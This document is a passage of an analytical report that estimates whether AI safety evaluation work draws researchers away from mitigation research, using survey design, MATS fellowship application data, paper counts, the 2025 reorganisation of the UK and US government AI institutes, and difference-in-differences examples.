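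where p is the true share, e is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The largest sample is needed when p is 0.5. With a margin of 10 percentage points, n₀ = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 96 people.

This assumes a very large population. If there are only N evaluators, each response covers a noticeable part of the whole, and the requirement falls to

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

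With 100 evaluators, that is 96 / 1.95, or about 49. With 300, which may be more realistic once company staff are included, it is about 73.

A margin of error of 10 points would be enough to tell a displacement ratio near 0.1 from one near 0.5, if each evaluator who names mitigation represents one lost researcher. A sample that gives this margin overall would be too small to compare small groups. The same margin within each group would require answers from 23 of the 30 graduates and 17 of the 20 former mitigation researchers. With so few people, the survey might as well go to everyone.

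Non-response is a bigger danger than a small sample. Suppose 49 of 100 evaluators reply and 20 of them, or 41 percent, say they would have done mitigation research. If the 51 who didn't reply were a random selection, the true share would probably be between 31 and 51 percent. But busy people, or people who find the question hostile, may be less likely to answer. If none of the 51 would have done mitigation research, the true share is 20 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 71 percent. If 90 people replied and 36 named mitigation, the true share would be between 36 and 46 percent, whatever the other 10 would have done. Paying people to respond would be worthwhile, since even the 2024 MATS survey got replies from fewer than half of the alumni, who presumably liked the programme.

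Memory is another problem, because an evaluator who has spent three years building tests may find it hard to imagine that she nearly did something else. In 2024, MATS asked its alumni a similar question about their publications, and 78 percent said that the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship, though "possibly" could mean almost anything. One alumnus gave the more useful answer that without MATS they would probably have practised coding for longer, and would likely have later spent some time on agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research. Many people would have done several things in turn, so the survey should ask what they would have done in each of the following two or three years.

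Loyalty could also bias the answers. Evaluators know that critics accuse their employers of taking people from mitigation research, so admitting to a mitigation offer might feel like siding with the critics. Evaluators who regret the move could instead exaggerate the offers they had. An independent researcher should therefore run the survey and keep respondents' names from their employers. It is also harder to give a slanted answer about offers than about intentions, and mitigation teams could check the answers against their own records. If evaluators report 12 declined mitigation offers and the teams' records show 20, the survey has missed some.

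Asking about offers also helps avoid counting the same job more than once. Forty evaluators might each say they would have gone into mitigation research, while thinking of the same ten jobs. Each answer could be correct if only that person had switched, but without evaluation all 40 would have competed for those jobs, and at most ten could have got them. Adding up the answers would overstate displacement by a factor of four, unless employers would have created more posts for such a strong group of applicants.

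The survey would also help with the dispute over how many of METR's staff came from AI safety. A ten-question form would show how many had done mitigation research and how many had only belonged to the same community as people who did.

### Following applicants to a fellowship

Fellowship applications avoid much of the trouble with memory, because applicants state their preferences before they know the result. In 2026 MATS accepted applications centrally for the first time. Its detailed analysis of the results begins with *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Of the 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the final stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

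Many applicants were open to both kinds of work. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the mentors by topic and gives the number of people who applied to each group:

| Type of research | Applied | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 699 | 60 |
| AI control and oversight | 627 | 59 |
| Interpretability | 604 | 41 |

Control and oversight is the closest of these to mitigation research. The first two rows total 1,326 applications, but MATS counts only 804 people at that stage in one analysis and 1,059 in another. Even with the larger count, at least 267 people applied to both groups, or 38 percent of those who applied to work on evaluations. With the smaller count, the minimum would be 75 percent.

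MATS put a few mentors who also work on safeguards or monitoring into the evaluation group, so the groups are not perfectly separated. The overlap is still some of the most direct evidence that evaluation and mitigation compete for the same newcomers, and it counts against the idea that most evaluators come from a separate pool of people who would never have considered mitigation.

Applicants also ranked the mentors they wanted to work with. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted a place. Forty of them went to their first choice, 21 to their second, and 18 to a mentor who wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted one. For the others who took a place in evaluation, the lists show which mentor they would have chosen next. MATS could count how often that mentor works on control. This would be close to the second-choice survey, but it wouldn't rely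 on people's memories.

The waiting list allows a stronger design, which compares applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one. The same comparison would work for grant applicants, but here mentors' rankings would replace a funder's scores. People on the waiting list weren't necessarily clearly worse, because applications are a poor guide to how fellows will perform. In the three earlier cohorts that MATS (2026) examined, applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

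If evaluation mentors' candidates got offers at the same rate as everyone else's, about 40 of the 60 received a place and 20 were waitlisted. Two years later, the results might look like this:

| Main work | Offered a place (40) | Waitlisted (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 24 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
| Mitigation research | 6 (15%) | 6 (30%) |
| Other | 10 (25%) | 8 (40%) |

The offer raised the share doing evaluation by 30 percentage points and lowered the share doing mitigation research by 15, so the ratio for these applicants is 0.5. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in mitigation runs from a fall of 38 points to a rise of 8. Five cohorts of that size would narrow it to a fall of between 5 and 25 points. MATS has application data from five cohorts, but the earlier ones were smaller, and because mentors reviewed their own applicants, someone would first have to recover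 the rankings.

People who just miss a place often apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 applicants in 2026 had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-timers. If many of the waitlisted group get evaluation places a year later, the two groups will look alike and the comparison will understate the effect of an offer. Researchers should keep each person in the group set by their first result, then calculate the ratio using the difference between the groups in how many people actually did evaluation, as in the example. For that, MATS would need to record when returning applicants had applied before and how far they got. It didn't do this in 2026 but now recommends it.

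As with grants, applicants who narrowly missed a place show what a person does without one, but not whether someone else fills the gap. Control mentors had 627 applicants and ranked 59, so if a talented person chose evaluation, the mentor may still have filled the place with the next candidate, who might have been almost as good. If so, evaluation would slightly lower the quality of new mitigation researchers without reducing their number. It would reduce the number only if mentors ran out of people they thought were good enough. Their reasons for leaving the other 568 applicants unranked would show how close they came to that.

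The number of places for each type of research depends on which mentors the fellowship accepts. For the winter of 2024–25, MATS had room for about 80 fellows, while 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total. When the total is fixed, extra places for evaluation have to come from other research, and in this case they seem to have come from interpretability. MATS had already planned, in its review of the previous winter's programme, to reduce the dominance of interpretability, and it deliberately increased the shares of evaluation and of oversight and control.

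This is modest evidence against displacement of mitigation research. Oversight and control gained share alongside evaluation, but they might have gained more if evaluation hadn't been growing too. MATS's records could show whether they would have. Twelve advisers scored the would-be mentors out of 10, and MATS generally accepted those with 7 or more, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. If the people it turned down in that middle range mostly wanted to supervise work on safeguards, while evaluators with similar scores got in, then evaluators took places that could have gone to mitigation researchers. That probably didn't happen if those turned down were mostly interpretability researchers.

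## Counts of published papers

A researcher who switches from developing safeguards to writing tests will eventually publish different papers, even if her job title stays the same. Several counts of AI safety papers show very fast growth, but the growth rates differ, and most of the counts weren't designed to separate evaluation from mitigation research.

### Conference papers

Silva counted safety papers at ten conferences. The conferences accepted 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

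Interpretability's part in this growth is a good illustration of how share and level can diverge:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability papers | about 19 | about 417 |
| Interpretability's share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Interpretability's share of all accepted papers | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell by two fifths, while the number of interpretability papers rose 22-fold. If interpretability had kept its 2020 share, it would have had 717 papers in 2025, 300 more than it did. This calculation can't show that those 300 papers were displaced, because it already assumes that the conferences would have accepted 1,282 safety papers in any case, so that each paper on another topic took the place of one on interpretability.

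The 2020 share is also unreliable. It is based on only 34 papers, so one paper changes it by about 3 percentage points. Silva marks shares from years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

Three other groups of topics grew from 18 percent of safety papers to 60 percent, or from about 6 papers to about 770. They cover robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling. Evaluation is only one part of them. Over the six years they contained:

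| Type of work | Papers |
|---|---|
| Alignment training, safeguards and other defences | 651 |
| Red-teaming | 422 |
| Evaluations and audits | 115 |
| Other, such as studies of scheming | 18 |

More than half of these papers, 651, are mitigation research. The three groups had only about 6 papers in 2020, so nearly all of the mitigation papers appeared later, at an average of about 130 a year. Published mitigation research therefore grew a great deal in absolute terms. The evaluation figure is probably far too low because it excludes the dataset and benchmark tracks.

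Silva's codebook also records the methods in each paper, with options that include a benchmark or dataset, a system evaluation, a training intervention and an intervention at inference (while the model is running). Yearly totals for these labels would be much closer to what a study of displacement needs than totals for the topic headings. Silva plans to release the coded papers once the study is accepted, so someone else could then count them.

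### Papers from AI companies

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one (39 percent) were about improving training on human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 (11 percent) about safety evaluations. Over this period, these companies published far more papers on mitigation than on evaluation.

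The lead may be smaller than it looks. A researcher who commented on the study thought the human feedback category included almost any paper on later-stage training that mentioned aligning a model. Training on human feedback also makes a chatbot more useful, so companies would do a lot of it even if they didn't care about safety.

The list is incomplete too. An early version left out some relevant papers because of a coding error, which Delaney and colleagues corrected in September 2024. The same commenter then estimated that the corrected list still missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers. The search covered only papers that the companies linked to on their websites and papers with certain title words on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The list is so short that if the search had missed five evaluation papers and nothing else,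 adding them would raise evaluation's share from 11 to 16 percent.

Delaney and colleagues give one total for the whole period, so their count can't show a trend. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, cover a longer period, January 2020 to March 2025. They collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, and used a language model to assign each paper to one of eight topics. They found that company research was increasingly concentrated on two topics, alignment and testing. Both grew markedly, which is evidence against the idea that growth in testing shrank alignment research.

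Strauss and colleagues compare two periods, 2020 to 2022 and 2023 to March 2025, rather than individual years. The first lasts 36 months and the second 27, so equal counts would mean the monthly rate had risen by a third. Their topic categories also mix evaluation with mitigation. "Testing and evaluation" includes making models robust to small changes, which is mitigation, and "alignment" includes work on deception, some of which only measures deception.

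### Preprints and the Shallow Review

The history of AI safety on LessWrong that lists the field's grants also has a count of arXiv papers. Its author ran a single search for phrases specific to AI safety and counted each paper once. Here are the results beside Silva's:

| Year | Conference papers | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | 126 | 778 |
| 2023 | 160 | 890 |
| 2024 | 580 | 2,191 |
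| 2025 | 1,282 | 3,813 |

The arXiv count was 351 in 2021 and grew about elevenfold over the next four years. Between 2023 and 2025 it a little more than quadrupled, while the conference count rose eightfold. Because these two reasonable methods differ by about a factor of two on the growth of the whole field, neither is likely to reveal a modest shortfall in one part of it.

The author also searched for particular topics. Papers on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, and papers on training models with human preferences rose from 25 to 1,777. Training with human preferences began as safety research but became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Counting all 1,777 papers as mitigation research would therefore show a large increase even if every safety researcher in the area had switched to writing benchmarks.

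The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 183 papers under twelve evaluation entries. Of these, 57 are about attacks on current models, and excluding them under a narrow definition of evaluation would leave 126. The whole review has about 800 links, so evaluation makes up very roughly 16 to 23 percent. The review leaves out tests of general capabilities.

The 2024 edition had about 300 links. The review's *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year, which would account for only about 60 of the 500 extra links. Most of the rest probably come from a more thorough search.

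### When both kinds of paper increase

Evaluation didn't grow by shrinking published mitigation research, since both rose at the same time, but mitigation might have grown even faster without evaluation. There were other reasons for both to grow after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, including more students, more money and better models to study.

AI research overall also grew quickly. Contaldi (2026) found that papers in arXiv's main AI category increased by 47 percent a year from January 2022 to November 2025. The number of mitigation papers could therefore have more than tripled in three years just by keeping pace with the rest of AI research.

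Any estimate of a shortfall in mitigation papers depends heavily on how the earlier trend is projected. Silva's total for all safety papers, for example, rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Projecting that growth into 2025 gives about 2,100 papers if the total grows at the same rate, or 1,000 if it grows by the same number of papers. The actual total was 1,282, about 820 below the first projection and 282 above the second. The count of mitigation papers could likewise show a shortfall under one projection and a surplus under the other.

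### Why papers are a poor measure of work

Even a perfect forecast would measure displacement in papers, while the dispute is mostly about people. The two are related as follows:

ratio in papers = ratio in people × (mitigation papers per person ÷ evaluation papers per person)

If benchmarks are quicker to produce than new training methods, paper counts make displacement look smaller than it is. Suppose a researcher needs four months to produce a benchmark and a year to produce a new training method. If she moves from mitigation to evaluation, mitigation loses one paper a year and evaluation gains three. The ratio of mitigation's loss to evaluation's gain is 1 in people but only 0.33 in papers. A short survey asking authors how many months of work went into each paper would provide the data to correct for this.

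Unpublished work could shift the result in the opposite direction. Strauss and colleagues report some evidence of a general decline in published research on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, which was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that its shift towards the Gemini product probably contributed. Only four papers in their database deal with moderation and filtering, although these are among the most common safeguards on commercial chatbots.

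Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might not publish its safety research, including that some methods also make models more capable, so publishing them would help competitors, and that sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Suppose a company completes 40 mitigation projects every year but publishes half of them in 2022 and 30 percent in 2025. Its mitigation papers fall from 20 to 12, although nobody has changed jobs. If the company keeps publishing its tests, the paper counts could look as if testing had displaced mitigation.

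Publication delays can hide a real change for a year or more. The spring 2025 ICLR conference, one of the ten in Silva's data, took submissions the previous autumn, and work on many of the papers had started long before that. Mitigation papers could keep appearing well after their authors had moved to evaluation. If mitigation projects take longer than evaluation projects, the first new benchmarks will come out while the last of the old mitigation papers are still awaiting publication, and both counts will rise.

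Search terms affect the counts too. Dropping the word "interpretability" from one search in the LessWrong history cut the number of matches severalfold, because researchers all over machine learning use the word. The searches also undercount agent foundations, one of the oldest branches of AI safety. It hardly appears in the results before 2024 because the name is newer than the work.

arXiv has also changed what it accepts. The Decoder reports that computer science review articles and position papers must now pass peer review before their authors can post them. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also allowed each person to submit only two new papers a month. A keyword count that runs across either change will compare unlike years.

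Papers also differ in value. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks that their makers had defined in advance. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. If many benchmarks add little to what earlier ones measured, a large rise in evaluation papers may represent a small rise in useful evaluation. Mitigation papers vary in quality too, but Yu and colleagues didn't review them.

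Weighting papers by citations makes a count depend on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data appear to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. They credit OpenAI's other papers with a total of 17,709 citations, so adding this one mitigation paper would raise the company's total by almost three quarters.

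### AI and the cost of writing papers

Language models have reduced the work of writing a paper, which could also conceal displacement. Suppose 100 mitigation researchers each publish one paper a year. Twenty of them leave to write benchmarks, and the other 80 use AI to publish 25 percent more. There are still 100 mitigation papers a year, although mitigation research has lost a fifth of its people.

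Researchers disagree about how much AI has increased research output. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked 168,553 authors from January 2022 to July 2024 and used a detector to find the first paper that each had apparently written with AI. After that point, authors on arXiv posted 36 percent more papers relative to authors who had not adopted AI.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argued in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this method can show an increase where none exists. Someone who posts five papers in a month has five chances to be flagged, so the first detection tends to come in a busy month. The months before it have no detections by definition, so they tend to be quiet. In a simulation where AI had no effect, output still appeared to rise after the first detection. They also found similar increases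 in the real data when they flagged papers at random or by neutral keywords, and when they used only papers from before ChatGPT.

The original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, responded in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) with methods that avoid this problem. They identified AI users from their 2023 papers and compared those users' output in early 2024 with early 2022. Output had risen by 17 percent, or by 25 percent with a stricter detector setting. A more conservative comparison, with authors who hadn't yet used AI or never did, gave about 7 percent. The team doesn't claim that AI caused the increase, since people who take up AI may differ from those who don't. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, cites separate estimates for the social and behavioural sciences of 15 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024,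 which are subject to the same doubts about who adopts AI.

If AI raises everyone's output by 7 percent, mitigation research could lose about 7 percent of its people to evaluation without publishing fewer papers. If AI raises output by 36 percent, mitigation research could lose more than a quarter of its people without publishing fewer papers.

These estimates are based mostly on chatbots, and newer AI agents can do much more of the work. Contaldi looked only at the number and type of arXiv submissions, without using detectors. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, the most in any month. Since December 2025, soon after the release of models that can work alone for long periods, the number of papers outside computer science has been 17 percent above its earlier trend. The number of mathematics papers not also listed under computer science roughly doubled in the year to September.

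The main AI category had no such jump, and papers on language processing were well below their previous trend. This suggests that agents have distorted counts of AI safety papers less than counts of mathematics papers, at least up to September 2026. But the AI trend was already so steep that a substantial effect could be hard to see.

The effect may also differ between evaluation and mitigation research. Contaldi found that the increase was generally larger in theoretical fields than in experimental ones, perhaps because AI can write and reason more easily than it can run a laboratory. Language models can write thousands of test questions in an afternoon, while a new training method still needs many training runs. If AI speeds up benchmark creation more than mitigation research, evaluation papers will increase even if no one changes field. Displacement measured in papers would then look smaller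 than it is.

### Following the same authors

A better test would be to follow individual authors who published mitigation research before the boom, and check whether those who took up evaluation went on to publish less mitigation research than similar authors who did not. Easier paper writing, new arXiv rules and the general growth of AI should affect both groups, so much of their influence would cancel out.

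The simplest version would date each person's switch from their first evaluation paper, but this runs into a variant of Renault's problem. Suppose someone writes exactly four mitigation papers every year and no evaluation papers, but coders mistakenly label 10 percent of her papers as evaluation. Her mitigation count is four a year before the first mistake and averages 3.6 a year afterwards, so her mitigation output seems to fall by 10 percent even though she never switched. Mitigation may also seem to rise after the switch if an author's output varies a lot, because the years before it have no evaluation papers and so will tend to be years with few papers of any kind.

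The methods in Kusumegi and colleagues' reply can be adapted to avoid this. One is to identify the switchers in one period and measure their output in others. For example, researchers could group authors by whether they published any evaluation in 2023, then compare their papers from 2021–22 and 2024–25. The authors in the two groups should have similar experience, employers and earlier output. The results might look like this:

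| Papers per author per year | 2021–22 | 2024–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation, authors who took up evaluation | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Mitigation, similar authors who did not | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Evaluation, authors who took up evaluation | 0.1 | 1.8 | +1.7 |
| Evaluation, similar authors who did not | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

Authors who took up evaluation published 0.8 fewer mitigation papers and 1.6 more evaluation papers a year than similar authors who did not. The displacement ratio is therefore 0.5 when measured in papers. If a mitigation paper takes twice as much work as an evaluation paper, the ratio is 1 when measured in researcher time.

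Authors who never took up evaluation may still be a poor comparison, because they might have been happier with their mitigation work. A second method compares the 2024 output of people who took up evaluation in 2023 with that of people who took it up in 2025. These two groups are probably more alike, because both eventually made the same choice.

A third method needs no date for the switch:

mitigation papers this year = β × (evaluation's share of the author's papers last year) + author effect + year effect

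The author effect accounts for some people always publishing more, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect everyone. A negative β means that authors publish less mitigation research after a year with more evaluation.

Researchers should first test any method on a meaningless switch, such as an author's first abstract containing the word "novel". If mitigation output falls after that too, the method is flawed. They should also check whether mitigation output was already falling before the real switch, since some people would have left mitigation research anyway.

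The study would need a fairly large sample. Suppose the change in authors' yearly mitigation output has a standard deviation of 2 papers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.8²

or 98 authors. Silva's ten conferences accepted only 160 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, many of them on interpretability, so they may not supply enough authors with an earlier record of mitigation research. Adding arXiv papers would help.

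Each author should get a fraction of the credit for a paper, as institutions do in Strauss and colleagues' count. Otherwise a mitigation researcher who contributes one test to a benchmark with 50 authors would seem to have switched to evaluation. Whoever does the count also needs a reliable way to identify authors. Contaldi points out that different authors with the same name are more often mistaken for one person in larger samples, and AI safety has grown so fast that this could create a false trend.

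Moves to AI companies are harder to account for. Someone who leaves a university for a company's safeguards team may stop publishing, so the data would show a sharp drop in her mitigation output just as she began doing more mitigation work. The study should therefore report results separately for people who stayed with the same employer, and check the others against career records.

Researchers could study newcomers separately by recording the topic of each person's first safety paper and comparing those whose supervisors took up evaluation with those whose supervisors did not. If the share of mitigation papers fell more in the first group than in the second after 2022, students were probably following their supervisors into evaluation.

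## The 2025 changes at the UK and US government institutes

A sudden cut in evaluation would be easier to interpret than the gradual changes in grants, careers and papers, which happened while much else in the field was changing too. If evaluation had been absorbing scarce researchers, some of them should move into mitigation research when a government closes its testing teams. Britain and the United States both reorganised their institutes in 2025, and several news outlets expected the American one to collapse. But changing an institute's name or remit does not free researchers for other work. This test requires a cut in evaluation funding or staff, and neither government seems to have made a large one.

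### Britain: a new name and a bigger budget

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Bias and freedom of speech were no longer part of its remit, according to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

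In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. The institute's remit would still cover risks from the models themselves and from people who misuse them. If anything, this gave evaluators more to do. A new criminal misuse team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which is closer to mitigation than testing is.

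The UK institute's funding seems to have gone up. The government's spending review gave it £240 million in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It had begun with £100 million, which also covered the taskforce that preceded it. The two sums may cover different numbers of years, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. In late 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the American institute's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million, which would fit £240 million spread over four years.

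The UK institute's parent department, DSIT, reported that by the end of the 2025–26 financial year the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. McAleese's count of the field put the institute at only 50 full-time equivalents in 2025, but that was a rough guess from public profiles, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the institute's staff grew in a year. That calculation would need an official headcount for January 2025.

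A small team could have closed even though the total grew. Researchers who studied bias may have left after the renaming, though few of them would have been obvious recruits for a team developing technical safeguards. The institute didn't drop every social question. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions a study the institute published in 2025, which found that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

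### The United States: cuts that mostly didn't happen

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early February 2025 after a year in the job. She had overseen agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to fire 497 people and that the firings would gut the institute.

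The plan covered employees on probation, which in the US government usually lasts for the first year. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some of the people who spoke to Bloomberg that day said officials had not yet decided how many employees to fire.

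Two weeks later NIST fired 73 people. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that run a semiconductor programme and that none of the 73 were technical staff. So at most 31 could have come from the institute, none of them researchers. Losing administrators may slow testing, but it doesn't give mitigation teams more researchers.

Hardly anyone at the institute lost an evaluation job, so hardly any of its technical staff would have moved to mitigation research over the following year even if the true displacement ratio were 1. Anyone who treats the date of the February headlines as the date of a cut could therefore see how few moved and falsely conclude that evaluation had displaced nothing.

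Resignations may have reduced the institute's staff more than the firings did. People who expect to lose their jobs have good reason to leave first, and ABC News mentions departures from the institute without saying how many or when. The technical staff could have shrunk considerably in 2025, but there is no public headcount to check.

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for it. Four are mainly evaluation: testing for national security risks, comparing American and foreign systems, looking for weaknesses in adversaries' systems, and developing tests with other agencies. The other two are to write security guidelines and voluntary standards and to represent American interests abroad.

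The new remit changed what the institute tests more than how much it is supposed to test. It emphasises "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. An evaluator studying whether American models deceive their makers might have felt less welcome and gone to work on safeguards. But if the institute replaced her with someone who tests Chinese models, the amount of evaluation would have stayed the same. Her move would be a result of the new remit, so it couldn't show what happens when evaluation shrinks.

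The institute's funding also held up. It was about $10 million in 2024, and IFP, an American think tank, estimates it at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute is a better test of whether one organisation can expand evaluation and mitigation together. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Our priority research areas* invites projects that "develop mitigations" to the risks from misaligned systems, so most of the programme counts as mitigation research.

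The programme began with over £15 million, or about $20 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The total reached £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 grants. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is designing a system meant to be safe from the start. Another supports work at Stanford on making training outcomes more predictable.

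Testing and mitigation research both grew at the same institute over roughly the same period, although mitigation research might have grown more if the institute had done less testing.

The programme added less than £27 million of new mitigation research. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the money comes from a coalition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the research agency ARIA. OpenAI's £5.6 million might otherwise have paid for alignment research inside the company. The announcement doesn't give the institute's own contribution.

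There is a good argument that the true ratio is negative here. Without the growth in evaluation, Britain might not have had an institute that could recruit alignment experts and persuade companies to contribute. Suppose that partners would have spent £9 million of the £27 million on mitigation research anyway, so £18 million was new. Suppose also that the institute spent £90 million on evaluation over the same period, and that its hiring took £9 million worth of work away from mitigation teams elsewhere. Despite this loss, mitigation would have gained £9 million overall, so the ratio would be −9/90, or −0.1.

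More than 800 teams applied for the grants, and the institute shortlisted 101. The 41 shortlisted proposals it didn't fund are worth examining. If reviewers thought most of them were good, mitigation research was short of money in 2025. If reviewers thought they were weak, a bigger grant budget would have achieved little, and evaluation can't have done much harm by using money that might have gone to the programme.

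In early 2026 the AI Security Institute expected to open a second round of the programme that summer. By August its page *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. If managers postponed the second round because testing needed the staff or the money, then testing displaced mitigation research even during an expansion. But they may have had unrelated reasons, such as wanting to see results from the first 60 projects.

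The institute also has smaller grant programmes. Nineteen days after the renaming, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, according to the UK government. Under the rules in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants should propose research that would not happen without the money. This does not rule out displacement, because the condition applies to the project rather than to the researcher. Someone who wins £200,000 to build a new test might have spent the year on safeguards without the grant, even if nobody else would have funded the test.

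### Difference-in-differences, step by step

If a government cut evaluation sharply, a difference-in-differences analysis would use a similar institute that had no cut to estimate how many evaluators would have moved into mitigation research anyway.

Take two invented institutes, each with 100 evaluators at the start of both 2024 and 2025. Institute A cuts evaluation early in 2025 and Institute B does not. A researcher lists everyone who was an evaluator at the start of each year and finds out what they were doing 12 months later:

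| Main work 12 months later | Evaluators at the start of 2024 | Evaluators at the start of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation research, Institute A (cut) | 5 | 17 | +12 |
| Mitigation research, Institute B (no cut) | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Evaluation, Institute A (cut) | 85 | 50 | −35 |
| Evaluation, Institute B (no cut) | 86 | 83 | −3 |

After the cut at Institute A, 12 more people went into mitigation research than in the year before. Institute B, which had no cut, saw an increase of 4, perhaps because mitigation teams everywhere were hiring. Subtracting those 4 leaves 8 people who moved because of the cut.

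By the same subtraction, the cut removed 35 − 3 = 32 people from evaluation. The displacement ratio is 8/32, or 0.25, so mitigation research gained one person for every four that evaluation lost. The other three found different work or none.

Simpler comparisons give different answers. Comparing Institute A before and after the cut gives a ratio of 12/35, or 0.34, which counts people who would have moved anyway. Comparing the two institutes only in the second year gives 9/33, or 0.27, which partly reflects that Institute A was already sending slightly more people into mitigation before the cut.

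The evaluation rows count people by the work they do, regardless of who employs them. If 30 evaluators leave a government institute for METR, the number of evaluators in the field doesn't change. A study that used the institute's headcount would overestimate the fall in evaluation and so underestimate the ratio.

The calculation assumes that, without the cut, the numbers at Institute A would have changed by as much as those at Institute B. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and it allows the institutes to start at different levels. Suppose Institute A is closer to the big AI companies, so that 8 more of its people, rather than 4, would have moved to mitigation in 2025 without the cut. The cut then accounts for only 4 moves, and the ratio falls by half, to 0.125.

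Researchers usually test the assumption by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends for several years beforehand. That is nearly impossible here because both governments created their institutes in late 2023, and the American one got its first director only a year before Kelly left.

### Choosing comparison institutes

Canada, Japan and Singapore also have AI safety institutes, but each is an imperfect match. Canada's is an obvious candidate because its researchers can easily take jobs in the United States and many work in the same specialties, but it is a better comparison for the American institute than for the British one. The Canadian institute, like the Australian one, helps to fund the Alignment Project. If the project creates mitigation jobs in Canada, Canadian evaluators will also start moving into mitigation, and subtracting their moves from the British ones will hide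 part of the effect.

Japan and Singapore are not among the project's listed partners, so they avoid that problem. But an evaluator in Tokyo probably has fewer mitigation teams nearby than one in London or San Francisco. If mitigation teams at American and British companies started hiring heavily in 2025, moves into mitigation would rise less in Japan even without any government's decision. The extra moves elsewhere would then look like an effect of the cut.

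The British institute would be a worse comparison for the American one, even though they do similar work. It changed in the same months and was hiring, and may have hired people who had left the American institute.

Two comparison groups in the US might be more useful than another country's institute. AI staff elsewhere in NIST had the same president, pay scales and fear of dismissal, so their departures would show how many people were leaving the government for reasons unrelated to evaluation. Staff at METR have much the same skills as the institute's evaluators but didn't work for the government, so their moves would show how attractive mitigation jobs had become. A result that holds in comparisons with both groups would be more believable than one that depends on a comparison with Japan.

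### What else changed in early 2025

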